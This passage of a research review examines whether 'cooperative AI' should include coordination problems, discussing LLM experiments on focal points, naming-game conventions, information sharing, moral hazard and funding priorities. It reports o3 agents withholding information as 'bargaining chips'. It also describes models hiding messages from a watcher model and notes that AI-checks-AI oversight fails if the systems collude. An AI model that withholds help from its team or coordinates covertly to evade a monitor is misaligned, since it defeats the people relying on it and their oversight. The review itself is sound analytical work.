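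| **Nottingham:** people | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| **Nottingham:** Llama | 2.21 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| **Nottingham:** Qwen | 1.99 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

On these figures, the models match about as often as people do, or more often. Aharon and colleagues write that people clearly beat the models in Nottingham, even when all the models come from one family, but their table shows the opposite for Llama. The claim may still hold for their main comparison, which pools seven models from three families, because models from different families agree less.

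The last column is more informative about coordination. People's answers converge only when they are rewarded for matching, whereas the models' answers are already concentrated without a reward, and the instruction to coordinate adds little. Much of the models' success seems to come from similar programs giving similar answers. This similarity is useful to someone who deploys many copies of one model, but it isn't good evidence that the models look for an answer that a partner would also find.

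The models' mistakes support this reading. One Nottingham question listed five times of the week. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. In another, the possible prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

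Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort didn't clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The model's written reasoning often grew more elaborate and then ended with the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the order between runs, so choosing the first option wasn't a reliable way for partners to match, as it would have been if they had seen the same list. At high effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 when the prompt stressed local culture, because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

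Prompts that stressed culture did raise the scores. In Nottingham, Llama's score rose to 2.66 and Qwen's to 2.31. But the standard prompt described the partner as another language model, while the cultural prompt for coordination described the partner as a person from Nottingham. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the reference to Nottingham and how much from the change to a human partner.

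A high score within a group also doesn't mean that its members could match anyone outside it. One question lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. When a prompt told the models to choose the option most unlike the rest, they chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, and scored 2.86. If a person who chose Florida were paired with a model that chose Ontario, both would get nothing.

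Aharon and colleagues tested mixed groups by combining people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's. On the Nottingham coordination questions, the mixed group scored 0.87 less than people alone. If the people scored their usual 2.18, the mixed group scored about 1.31. Roughly half the pairs consist of one person and one model. Even if the model's answers matched each other only by chance, these mixed pairs would score 1.03, almost exactly chance. The test was hard because the standard prompt had told the model to match another model. With the cultural prompt, the gap fell to 0.49.

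The same researchers also tried a game with some conflict, the Bargaining Table. Two players see discs of different values on a nine-by-nine board and, without talking, assign each disc to one player or the other. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Each disc is a battle of the sexes in which the player who gives way gets nothing. Once two players agree on a disc, neither gains by changing their choice alone, so they have a conflict of interest without a temptation to defect.

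When GPT-oss-120B was paired with choices students had made earlier, the two sides together averaged about 61 points, compared with 51 when students played both sides. A player who gave each disc to whoever sat nearer did slightly better, at about 66. Two players who claimed everything would have lost 42 points between them. GPT-oss-120B did much better than the smaller GPT-oss model, but more reasoning again made no difference. Aharon and colleagues describe the model's play as cooperative. But giving each disc to the nearer player is both the generous rule and the obvious one in this game, so the result doesn't show whether the model was yielding or only following the layout.

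### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Agents that meet repeatedly don't need to find a focal point on the first attempt. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2024) used a standard experiment called the naming game to test whether groups of language models would settle on a shared word without anyone directing them. As *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes their design, each round pairs two agents at random, and each agent chooses a word from a short list. A match earns a reward and a mismatch brings a penalty, so the agents' interests are fully aligned. The groups reached a consensus even though each agent dealt with only one partner at a time.

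*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) explains that groups settled on some words more often than others, even when individual agents had started without a preference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose agents are equally likely to start with word A or word B. After a mismatch, an agent that used A switches 30% of the time, and one that used B switches 20% of the time. Mismatches then move the group towards B on average, though a test of any agent's first choice would show no bias. So we can't predict a group's convention just by asking one model what it prefers.

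Small groups of agents that always used a different word could also overturn an established convention. The other agents need no bribe or threat to switch, because their only goal is to match. If they keep meeting agents that use the different word, using it too becomes the better choice. Pure common interest therefore helps a convention form, but doesn't protect it from a minority that never switches.

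The critics named in the reply's title argued that such behaviour looks no different from models repeating their training data, and called some of it trivial. The researchers answered that they had wanted to see how groups of models behave in an established experiment, not to prove that conventions arise under any conditions. Since the naming game is a standard experiment, the models' training data may well include descriptions of it. That matters more for claims about how conventions begin than for predicting whether a group of agents will agree. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

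### When help is free

In the experiments so far, agents had to anticipate each other or settle whose preference would win. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed both difficulties in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents, all running the same model, worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. Each began with some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always had two tasks to do. Completing a task took four particular pieces, most of which other agents held, and earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could ask for pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as they liked at no charge, and they kept a copy of any piece they sent. They were told to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate to do so.

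An agent does best by asking everyone who holds what it lacks, sending whatever others request, and submitting each task once it is ready. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204, which is used as the ceiling.

None of the eight models, mostly from 2025, came close to it without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%, o3-mini 50% and OpenAI's more capable o3 only 17%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. The models' results had a correlation of 0.16 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to establish that the two are unrelated.

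Unlike the drivers, these agents didn't have to guess what anyone else would do, so they didn't face the same kind of coordination problem. To see what kind of game they were in, suppose there are only two agents, and each holds one piece that the other needs, worth 1 to whoever receives it.

| What each agent counts | Both send | Only one sends | Neither sends | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
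| The group's revenue | 2 each | 1 each | 0 each | Send |
| Its own revenue | 1 each | 0 to the sender, 1 to the other | 0 each | Either |
| Its lead over the other | 0 each | −1 to the sender, 1 to the other | 0 each | Withhold |

If the agents pursue the goal they were instructed to pursue, the game is one of harmony, like that of the rowers who each have a full set of oars. An agent that cares only about its own revenue has no temptation to defect but no reason to help either, and over many rounds it might even hold pieces back to get something in return. An agent that wants to beat the others should never send anything, and it could keep score because the prompt showed every agent's revenue. A team reasoner, who asks what the group should do, would have no difficulty. The experiment therefore tests whether models act on a common goal they are given.

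### Unwilling or unable?

A team may complete few tasks because its members won't share or because they forget to ask. To separate the two causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece from every listed holder, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

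| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shares information well but is poor at requesting it, so automating its requests nearly triples its output. o3's main problem is sending information, since automating its requests changes almost nothing and automating its replies brings its output close to the maximum. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information.

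The case against o3 is fairly strong. Each agent had to write private notes on its strategy, and the researchers searched these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first. They found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". That second note suggests a misunderstanding, because a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. The printed instructions use the word "transfer" and don't include this fact. An agent may therefore believe that it loses information by helping, though it could have seen otherwise by checking its own list after sending something.

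The case against o3-mini is much weaker. When nothing was automated, its agents answered 94.6% of requests, according to the main results, and the team finished half the possible tasks. If the agents had kept sending as before, automating their requests should have helped or at worst changed nothing, but output fell by two-thirds.

The share of requests answered fell to 76.5%, but that drop is too small to explain the result. If each piece arrived with probability 0.765 in any round, and the system asked again for whatever was missing, an agent would have all four pieces after one round 34% of the time and after two rounds 80% of the time. It would wait about 1.9 rounds on average instead of one, which would bring the team down to roughly two-thirds of the ceiling, whereas the team actually fell to 17%. This estimate assumes that refusals are random; the damage would be greater if the same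 agents kept refusing to send the same pieces.

With requests automated, o3-mini's agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with 95% when nothing was automated. An agent that fails to submit such a task isn't withholding anything from the others, so this version of the experiment didn't isolate willingness to share, although Yadav and colleagues designed it to do so. Perhaps the stream of automatic requests distracted the agents from their own work. GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern. It answered 65% of requests when they were automatic, up from 45%, but its output halved.

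The notes don't show o3-mini planning to withhold either. Only 0.1% of them contained the phrases common in o3's notes. The published figures for o3-mini also conflict. For what appears to be the same set-up, its response rate is 94.6% in one table and 70.5% in another, and its output is 102.8 tasks per run in one and 27.2 in another. We can say that o3-mini's agents did badly when they had to deal with automatic requests, but not that they were unwilling to help.

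Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents to 20 and reported that the models' efficiency collapsed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 99.8% to 73.2%. These two figures are not comparable, because the first is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while every efficiency figure for 20 agents is the number of tasks completed divided by 400, roughly the new ceiling. On the second measure, Gemini fell only from about 80% to 73% and o3-mini from 51% to 47%, though DeepSeek-R1 fell by about half, from 42% to 20%.

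### What helped

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. They spelled out the best policy in three short steps, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, and they hid the other agents' revenues.

| Change in tasks completed | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sending | Revenues hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
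| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

According to Yadav and colleagues, explicit steps help models that lack competence, and bonuses help models that don't cooperate. The result for o3 fits, since the bonus nearly tripled its output, though only to about half the ceiling. But GPT-5-mini, which they also class as uncooperative, gained more from the steps than from the bonus. One step was to send information to agents who had asked for it, so the steps addressed reluctance as well as confusion.

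The bonus shouldn't matter to an agent that follows its instructions, because sending was already the best way to raise the group's revenue. But it gave an agent concerned with its own revenue a reason to send, where before it had been indifferent. The large effect on o3 therefore suggests that its agents gave weight to their own earnings, though the bonus may also have served as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

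Several models did better with the revenues hidden, as we would expect if seeing revenues had made the agents competitive, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had been sharing well, did worse. The researchers also removed system messages and the agents' memory of their own notes, so we can't attribute these changes to hiding the revenues alone.

### Does one ability predict the other?

None of these studies shows that a model that coordinates well will also resist temptation, or the reverse. Among the older work, Akata and colleagues come closest. Across their five models, scores on the prisoner's dilemma family and the biased games have a correlation of 0.83. But their scoring rewards successful defection, so the correlation mostly shows that models that earn more for themselves in one family also do so in the other. With only five models, a correlation that high could also arise by chance.

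*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In the basic game, two agents each face a choice with a hidden danger that only the other can discover. Each agent can either answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and lose a further *k* to check the other's danger and post a warning. An agent that avoids its danger and chooses correctly gets 0.15. If both agents do so, each gets another 0.50.

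We can turn these rewards into a payoff table if we assume that an agent that isn't warned falls into the trap, which the game places at the most attractive option. "Cooperate" means checking for the other agent.

| Cost *k* | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.35 | Stag hunt |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.35 | Both do better by not checking |

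The game is a stag hunt when *k* is below 0.15 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 0.15 and 0.30. By raising this one cost, Malenfant in effect ran the same models on both games. When *k* was zero, Opus checked 100% of the time, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 77% and Fable 56%. At 0.15, where the temptation to defect begins, Sol checked 99% of the time but Fable only 6%. At 0.30, where the joint gain falls to zero, Sol checked 70% of the time, Opus 46% and Muse 8%.

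Opus thus checked more than Muse at both ends, as we would expect if the two abilities go together. But checking requires the same steps at every cost, so a model that is bad at those steps will do badly in both games, however it responds to temptation. The reported rates are also for costs at the borders of the dilemma, not inside it.

Another of Malenfant's experiments suggests that an agent can be more willing to cooperate and still succeed less often. Scripted partners always did their part, so checking was certain to bring the team its reward, but the agent's share was sometimes too small to make up for what it lost by checking. Fable checked in 98% of the cases where checking left it worse off, and Opus in 46%. The order reversed in the full game, which had no scripted partners. Even when *k* was zero, pairs of Fable agents never reached the team's goal, while pairs of Opus agents reached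 it 93% of the time.

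## What follows if cooperative AI includes coordination?

The ten agents in Yadav and colleagues' imaginary company all had the same goal, but when they ran on five of the eight models, they finished fewer than half the tasks they could have. Whether research on such failures counts as cooperative AI affects which projects get funded, how researchers test agents and which remedies they try.

### How the field describes itself

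Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make the case for the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They define problems of cooperation as ones in which agents could improve their joint welfare but are "not easily able to do so". This definition doesn't require a temptation to defect. Their everyday examples include scheduling meetings and driving on highways, so the two drivers on the narrow road have a problem of cooperation. Skyrms's rowers, who each have a full set of oars, don't, because they easily reach the best result. But in a footnote Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation more loosely, as a mutually beneficial set of actions that agents take when a worse set was possible. The rowers could both have rested, so on that description they do cooperate.

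The definition is wide partly because Dafoe and colleagues wanted to move AI research away from games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where it had its most famous successes. They sorted research on multi-agent situations by keyword and looked at which papers cited it. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10–15% of these citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. For the purpose of moving research away from pure conflict, Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma belong together, because both offer a joint gain and chess doesn't.

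Within this wide field, Dafoe and colleagues don't treat problems like Hi-Lo as central. When a machine has exactly the same goals as its user, their interests are purely common, which Dafoe and colleagues call "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems". "Edge" partly describes its position, since they place common interest at one end of a range like Schelling's. But they also write that the field's main problems are "horizontal" ones, which arise among several principals, the people or organisations that agents act for. They leave "vertical" problems, between one person and one machine, mostly to research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems' goals match what their users intend.

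A horizontal problem need not involve conflict. Two bus companies may want nothing from each other's self-driving buses except that they pass safely. The problem is horizontal because there are two principals, but the buses are playing the drivers' matching game. Dafoe and colleagues call both horizontal and vertical problems "coordination problems", so they don't use "coordination" to mean that no one is tempted to defect.

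*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents by what the agents want and what we want from them. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to cooperate. They are in conflict when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. They collude when they cooperate where we don't want them to, such as in a market. Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination the simplest kind of cooperation failure, so they count coordination as part of the subject. They also expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse with better AI, because in those cases the agents' own aims work against the outcome we want.

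This scheme handles borderline games awkwardly. Hammond and colleagues say that agents have a common interest only if they rank all outcomes identically, and they call any outcome of a mixed-motive game "conflict" if the agents miss a joint gain. The stag hunt is a mixed-motive game by this test, so two hunters who both settle for hares out of doubt are in "conflict", though neither was tempted to desert the other. But Hammond and colleagues also allow that miscoordination can occur where interests mostly coincide, so two careful researchers could classify the same failed stag hunt differently, one as conflict and the other as miscoordination.

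### What the Cooperative AI Foundation funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research in the field, backed by a $15 million commitment. One question it asks of any research area is whether the work is "likely to be done anyway", which explains much of its attitude to coordination.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an introductory course, says the field is "primarily focused on mixed-motive settings" because most real interactions are of this kind and because such settings produce especially important and difficult problems. It adds that commercial incentives are more likely to drive work on agents that share all their objectives.

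The Cooperative AI Foundation was plainer with grant applicants. It wrote in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it believed the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and that it was much less likely to score fully cooperative work highly. It would generally not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person. It also preferred projects that could help on a very large scale to narrower applications, such as coordination between autonomous vehicles. It said on its research area page *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* that it did not expect to fund any work in which agents share rewards.

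In June 2026 the Foundation and several partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind, offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents. The announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), names four priorities:

- realistic environments for testing agents
- the science of agent networks
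- the systems for identity, reputation and commitment that agents rely on
- oversight of agents already in use

The funders set their scope by the number of principals involved. They wanted research on agents that many actors build and deploy. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, they ruled out solutions that depend on one principal controlling every agent, as well as work that mainly raises agents' general cooperative capabilities without a clear safety motivation. But they didn't rule out coordination. The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for ways of choosing what to reveal to which agents in order to "promote cooperation or reduce miscoordination".

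So the bus companies' problem, which would probably have scored poorly in 2025, could fit the 2026 call if someone showed that it mattered for safety. A problem within a single company's team of agents would be a weaker fit for either call. The funders note that most multi-agent systems today are teams run by a single actor, but they are betting that systems with agents run by different actors will matter more.

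### The case for including coordination

Hammond and colleagues showed in an experiment how agents with the same aim can fail. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31.

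The experimenters gave the two models incompatible rules, so we can infer little from the 77.5% failure rate about how often such failures will happen elsewhere. But each model behaved correctly by the standard it had learned, so a developer who tested either one alone, or with a copy of itself, would have found nothing wrong. Testing whether it could resist a temptation to defect would not have revealed the problem either.

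Many real tasks also contain both kinds of problem. Dafoe and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. A car has to know which side of the road people use and whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has seen it. These are problems of understanding, and everyone gains if the car gets them right. Other situations also require trust. When a car needs to cross several busy lanes, another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car will move on and not stay in the gap. A driver waiting for a parking space would let the cars behind her pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space. A laboratory that worked only on the parking problem might produce cars that keep their promises but don't understand traffic well enough to avoid blocking an ambulance.

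Their other example is pandemic preparation. Countries gain by harmonising their responses so that supply chains don't break down needlessly. They may also agree to share supplies, then face great pressure in a crisis to break the agreement. A hospital could run out of masks because two governments wrote incompatible customs rules or because one of them kept the masks, and the hospital couldn't tell which from the shortage alone.

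Researchers who expect a dilemma may see one where there is none. Snidal and, later, Stastny and colleagues made similar complaints about their own fields. In practice, the mistake can lead to the wrong remedy. If two companies' delivery robots keep blocking the same doorway, an investigator who assumes that each is trying to gain an advantage will propose fines, when a rule about who goes first would be enough.

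There is also a reason to work on coordination now. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation depends on vocabularies, precedents and protocols that people established earlier, and they worry that early AI systems could lock in poor ones. Even if more capable agents coordinate better, they may do so on an inferior standard that earlier agents settled on.

### The case for leaving it out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's strongest argument is about incentives. A company whose own agents miscoordinate bears all the damage, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. If ten companies' agents fish the same lake, a company whose agents take too much gets the extra fish and bears only part of the damage. We should therefore expect companies to spend too little on protecting the lake, and a charity with a few million dollars can do more good there. The Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI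 Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, tests every proposal on this point by asking applicants whether some market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem.

By that test, though, what matters is who bears the loss, and a temptation to defect is only one reason it might fall on somebody else. Suppose two companies' agents can't understand each other's messages. Both companies would gain from a shared protocol, but each would rather the other did the work of switching. A large company might even prefer that its agents work badly with a small rival's, so that customers buy everything from the large one. Neither company would be tempted to leave a shared protocol once they had one, but the market may still be slow to produce it. The argument from incentives therefore counts against funding work on coordination within one company's team, but much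 less against funding work on coordination between companies.

It also rests on an expectation about what developers will do, which the Foundation doesn't support with figures. The expectation is plausible, because spelling out the best policy helped several of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested, and a company that noticed the problem could quickly do the same. There is less support for the hope that general progress will fix miscoordination, since experiments on language models so far have found no clear link between a model's capability and how well it coordinates.

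A second worry is that if common interest is enough for a problem to belong to cooperative AI, then so does every study of one assistant helping one user, and the field would absorb the much larger field of alignment. Dafoe and colleagues answer this by taking agents' fundamental preferences as given. Suppose a household robot and its owner both want to lay the table, and both go for the plates. The robot wants the right thing but has misjudged what its owner would do next, so they have a coordination problem. If the robot would rather tidy the cupboard, it has the wrong goal, which is an alignment problem.

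The distinction is clear in principle, but we often don't know what an AI system is pursuing. In the case of the o3 agents that withheld information, a researcher would have to find out whether the agents were confused or had the wrong goal before she could say whether she was studying coordination or alignment.

The word "cooperative" could also lose its meaning. Dafoe and colleagues warned that without a precise scope, "Cooperative AI" might gather an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and blend into "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. Including coordination makes this more likely, because almost any improvement in a model, such as reading faster or forgetting less, helps it work with partners. If its developer then advertises it as more cooperative, customers may reasonably think it is less likely to take advantage of them, even though a test of teamwork wouldn't show that.

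### What does a high score in Hanabi show?

Dafoe and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers on learning agents were turning towards games of pure common interest, such as Hanabi and Overcooked. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The players can give only a limited number of hints, and they share one score. In the video game Overcooked, players work in a cramped kitchen and share a score for the dishes they serve.

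These games are hard, and a high score shows skill. A Hanabi player has to work out why her partner gave one hint rather than another, which means thinking about what he believes she knows. But the players share one score, so none of them can gain by letting the others down. A high score therefore can't show whether an agent would pass up a gain at a partner's expense.

A small change to the scoring would introduce that possibility. Suppose two cooks can each either prepare food or wait at the counter to carry out whatever is ready. If both prepare, they serve six dishes. If one prepares, they serve four, and the one who waits carries out all of them. If both wait, they serve two. The first row of the table scores each cook by the total number of dishes served, as in Overcooked, and the second scores each cook only by the dishes they carry out.

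| What a cook scores for | Both prepare | Only one prepares | Both wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dish served | 6 each | 4 each | 2 each | Prepare |
| Dishes she carries out | 3 each | 0 to the one who prepares, 4 to the other | 1 each | Wait |

The kitchen and the possible moves are the same in both rows. Under the shared score, the choice is a harmony game in which the cooks only have to keep out of each other's way, while under separate scores it is a prisoner's dilemma. A program that learned to cook under the shared score had no reason to wait at the counter, so we can't infer from its performance there what it would do under separate scores.

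Some coordination skills might even harm cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues report that researchers think Hanabi calls for recursive reasoning, in which one player thinks about what another thinks she thinks. They also describe how such reasoning can undermine cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth round because there are no later rounds to influence. If each knows that the other sees this, cooperating in the ninth round can't change what happens in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth as well. Each further step back requires one more level of knowledge about the other player. Players who can reason back to the first round defect from the start, while those who lose track after a few levels can keep cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues offer this as a theoretical case, and add some evidence that people give more to a common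 fund when they have to decide quickly.

Both abilities also need to be tested with other developers' agents. Machines that cooperate with one another can depend on a narrow set of strategies, as Dafoe and colleagues note, citing the research on Overcooked. Two copies of one program may share a habit that no one else has, such as always passing on the left. Copies can also look more trustworthy than they are. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent might reason in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself. It expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it expects the copy to cooperate if it cooperates. An agent that reasons this way could cooperate with its copies every time and still defect against everyone else.

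Researchers can use shared resources to test agents that are tempted to defect. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, in which groups of language models fish a lake, graze a pasture or manage pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, and the resource collapses if they all do. Its designers tested 15 models in 2024, and even the best kept the resource going only 54% of the time. Unlike Hanabi players, these agents had a motive to defect. But a collapse doesn't prove that they acted on it, since they may have miscalculated how many fish the lake could spare.

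If a developer averages scores from coordination tasks and dilemmas, the result depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds on 95% of coordination tasks and 25% of dilemmas, while another succeeds on 60% of each. If half the tasks are dilemmas, both agents score 60. If only a fifth are, the first agent scores 81 and the second still scores 60, so the agent that defects more often looks far more cooperative. Coordination tasks may well be in the majority because everyone agrees on what a good result is, which makes them easier to score.

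Scoring coordination tasks and dilemmas separately is better, but an agent's score on a dilemma still depends on both its skill and its restraint from defecting. An evaluator can separate the two by giving the agent the same task twice, once with a gain from defecting and once without, much as Malenfant did by varying a single cost.

| Invented results | Success without temptation | Success with temptation |
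|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 40% |
| Agent B | 45% | 40% |

The two agents do equally well in the dilemma. A can do the task but mostly stops when stopping benefits it. The temptation hardly affects B, which fails more than half the time anyway. B's developer should work on its skills, but more skill won't fix A's problem.

### Which remedy for which failure?

Dafoe and colleagues go through four small games, each needing a little more than the one before. In the first, two researchers each choose one of two problems to work on. One of them prefers problem C whatever happens. The other will work on either as long as they work together.

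| | Second researcher: C | Second researcher: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First researcher: C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **First researcher: D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The second researcher always does better with C, so if the first knows this, he chooses C too. The only thing he may lack is information about what she wants, and without it he should choose C only if he thinks she is more than about 52% likely to choose it.

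In the stag hunt, the players need to talk as well as know the payoffs. In chicken, talk may fail because a driver who wants the other to swerve can pretend not to have heard. A driver who commits to going straight will make the other swerve, but if both commit, they crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. With the payoffs Dafoe and colleagues use, the other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by cheating, whereas cheating a partner who cooperated regardless would bring 1.5.

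Hammond and colleagues describe a simple solution for agents that share a goal, in which one agent announces what it will do and the rest follow. The leader has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to disobey. Coordination is harder when agents can't talk, perhaps because they have a split second to react or must keep data private. They then need a convention set in advance. The two models with different rules for ambulances needed only to know which country they were in. A fine for pulling over to the wrong side would not have helped, since each model was already trying to clear the road.

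Agents that can talk also need to mean the same things by their words. If two companies' agents control different software, one may take "close the file" to mean saving it, while the other takes it to mean deleting it. Hammond and colleagues suggest shared protocols for such cases, and mention research in which even "silly rules", which had no direct effect on anyone's payoff, helped groups adapt.

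None of this would stop agents from overfishing the lake, since they may overfish even when they understand one another perfectly. For this problem, Hammond and colleagues look to rewards and penalties that agents can impose on one another, and to ways of making commitments that others can check. The Foundation's refusal to fund shared rewards in this area makes sense because a designer who gives all the agents one common score has assumed away the temptation to defect. The method also won't work on agents that belong to rival companies.

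Agents that all want some agreement but prefer different ones fall between these two cases. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research spoke at the August 2026 school about how agents can settle on a good outcome when a game has several equilibria. One approach he described is to look for changes that improve the result whichever equilibrium the agents choose. Choosing among equilibria is a coordination problem, and it has a place in a programme that puts mixed motives first. If the field excluded coordination altogether, it would also exclude part of its work on bargaining.

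### Cooperation at someone else's expense

"Joint welfare" means the welfare of those cooperating. Suppose two shops agree to keep prices high, and each gains 3 while their customers lose 8. The shops have solved their problem, but the shops and their customers together are 2 worse off. Dafoe and colleagues give other examples, including students who share answers in an exam and criminals who use reputation systems to find reliable partners.

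The best-known case involving algorithms comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% across all markets with competition, and by 28% where two stations competed. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. The evidence is indirect, because it covers margins and not how the programs set their prices. But the programs wouldn't have needed to communicate to collude, since each could detect the other's price and respond.

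Each petrol station could gain by undercutting the other, so its restraint is cooperation even on the narrow view. Other harmful cases involve no temptation to defect. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary text for another to find, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 18%. The models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge the watcher lacked.

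The sender and receiver wanted the same thing, but they had to find an interpretation that both would think of and a third party wouldn't. This is Schelling's focal point problem with the added requirement of excluding someone, as in Moore and Berkowitz's telephone game. Several proposals for making AI safe have one system check another's work, and these proposals fail if the two systems can coordinate on a way to let problems pass.

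Researchers who improve coordination therefore can't assume that their work is harmless because nobody in their games has a motive to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually be good for people overall. They argue that such gains help the cooperators directly, while gains in the ability to threaten or deceive tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also note that larger cooperative groups have historically tended to outdo smaller, more predatory ones. The hypothesis is weakest where the skill isn't widely shared, as when petrol stations get better at coordinating prices but their customers don't get better at bargaining.

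### Three policies

Researchers could count every joint gain as cooperation and report one result, study only mixed-motive problems, or study both coordination and mixed-motive problems and report the results separately. The table shows how they would describe four cases under each policy.

| Case | Include everything | Mixed motives only | Include both, report separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's agents forget to share data | Failed cooperation | Outside the field | Failed coordination |
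| Two companies' cars pull over to opposite sides | Failed cooperation | Outside the field | Failed coordination |
| Ten companies' agents empty a lake | Failed cooperation | Failed cooperation | Probably gave in to temptation |
| Two shops' pricing agents keep prices high | Successful cooperation | Successful cooperation | Resisted temptation, harmed customers |

Including coordination in cooperative AI fits the definition that Dafoe and colleagues gave, and it keeps people who work on related problems talking to each other. But it also puts the first three cases under one label, though they need different remedies, and it lets a developer use a Hanabi score to suggest that a model is trustworthy.

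Restricting the field to mixed-motive problems protects a small budget and keeps attention on problems that companies may neglect. It would be the best policy if each coordination failure concerned only one company. The clearest objection is the case of the cars that block the ambulance, where neither company can fix the problem alone and the patient is harmed. The restriction is also hard to apply. Passengers in two self-driving cars on one road have slightly different interests, because each would like to arrive first, and a strict reader could use this to count nearly any case as mixed-motive.

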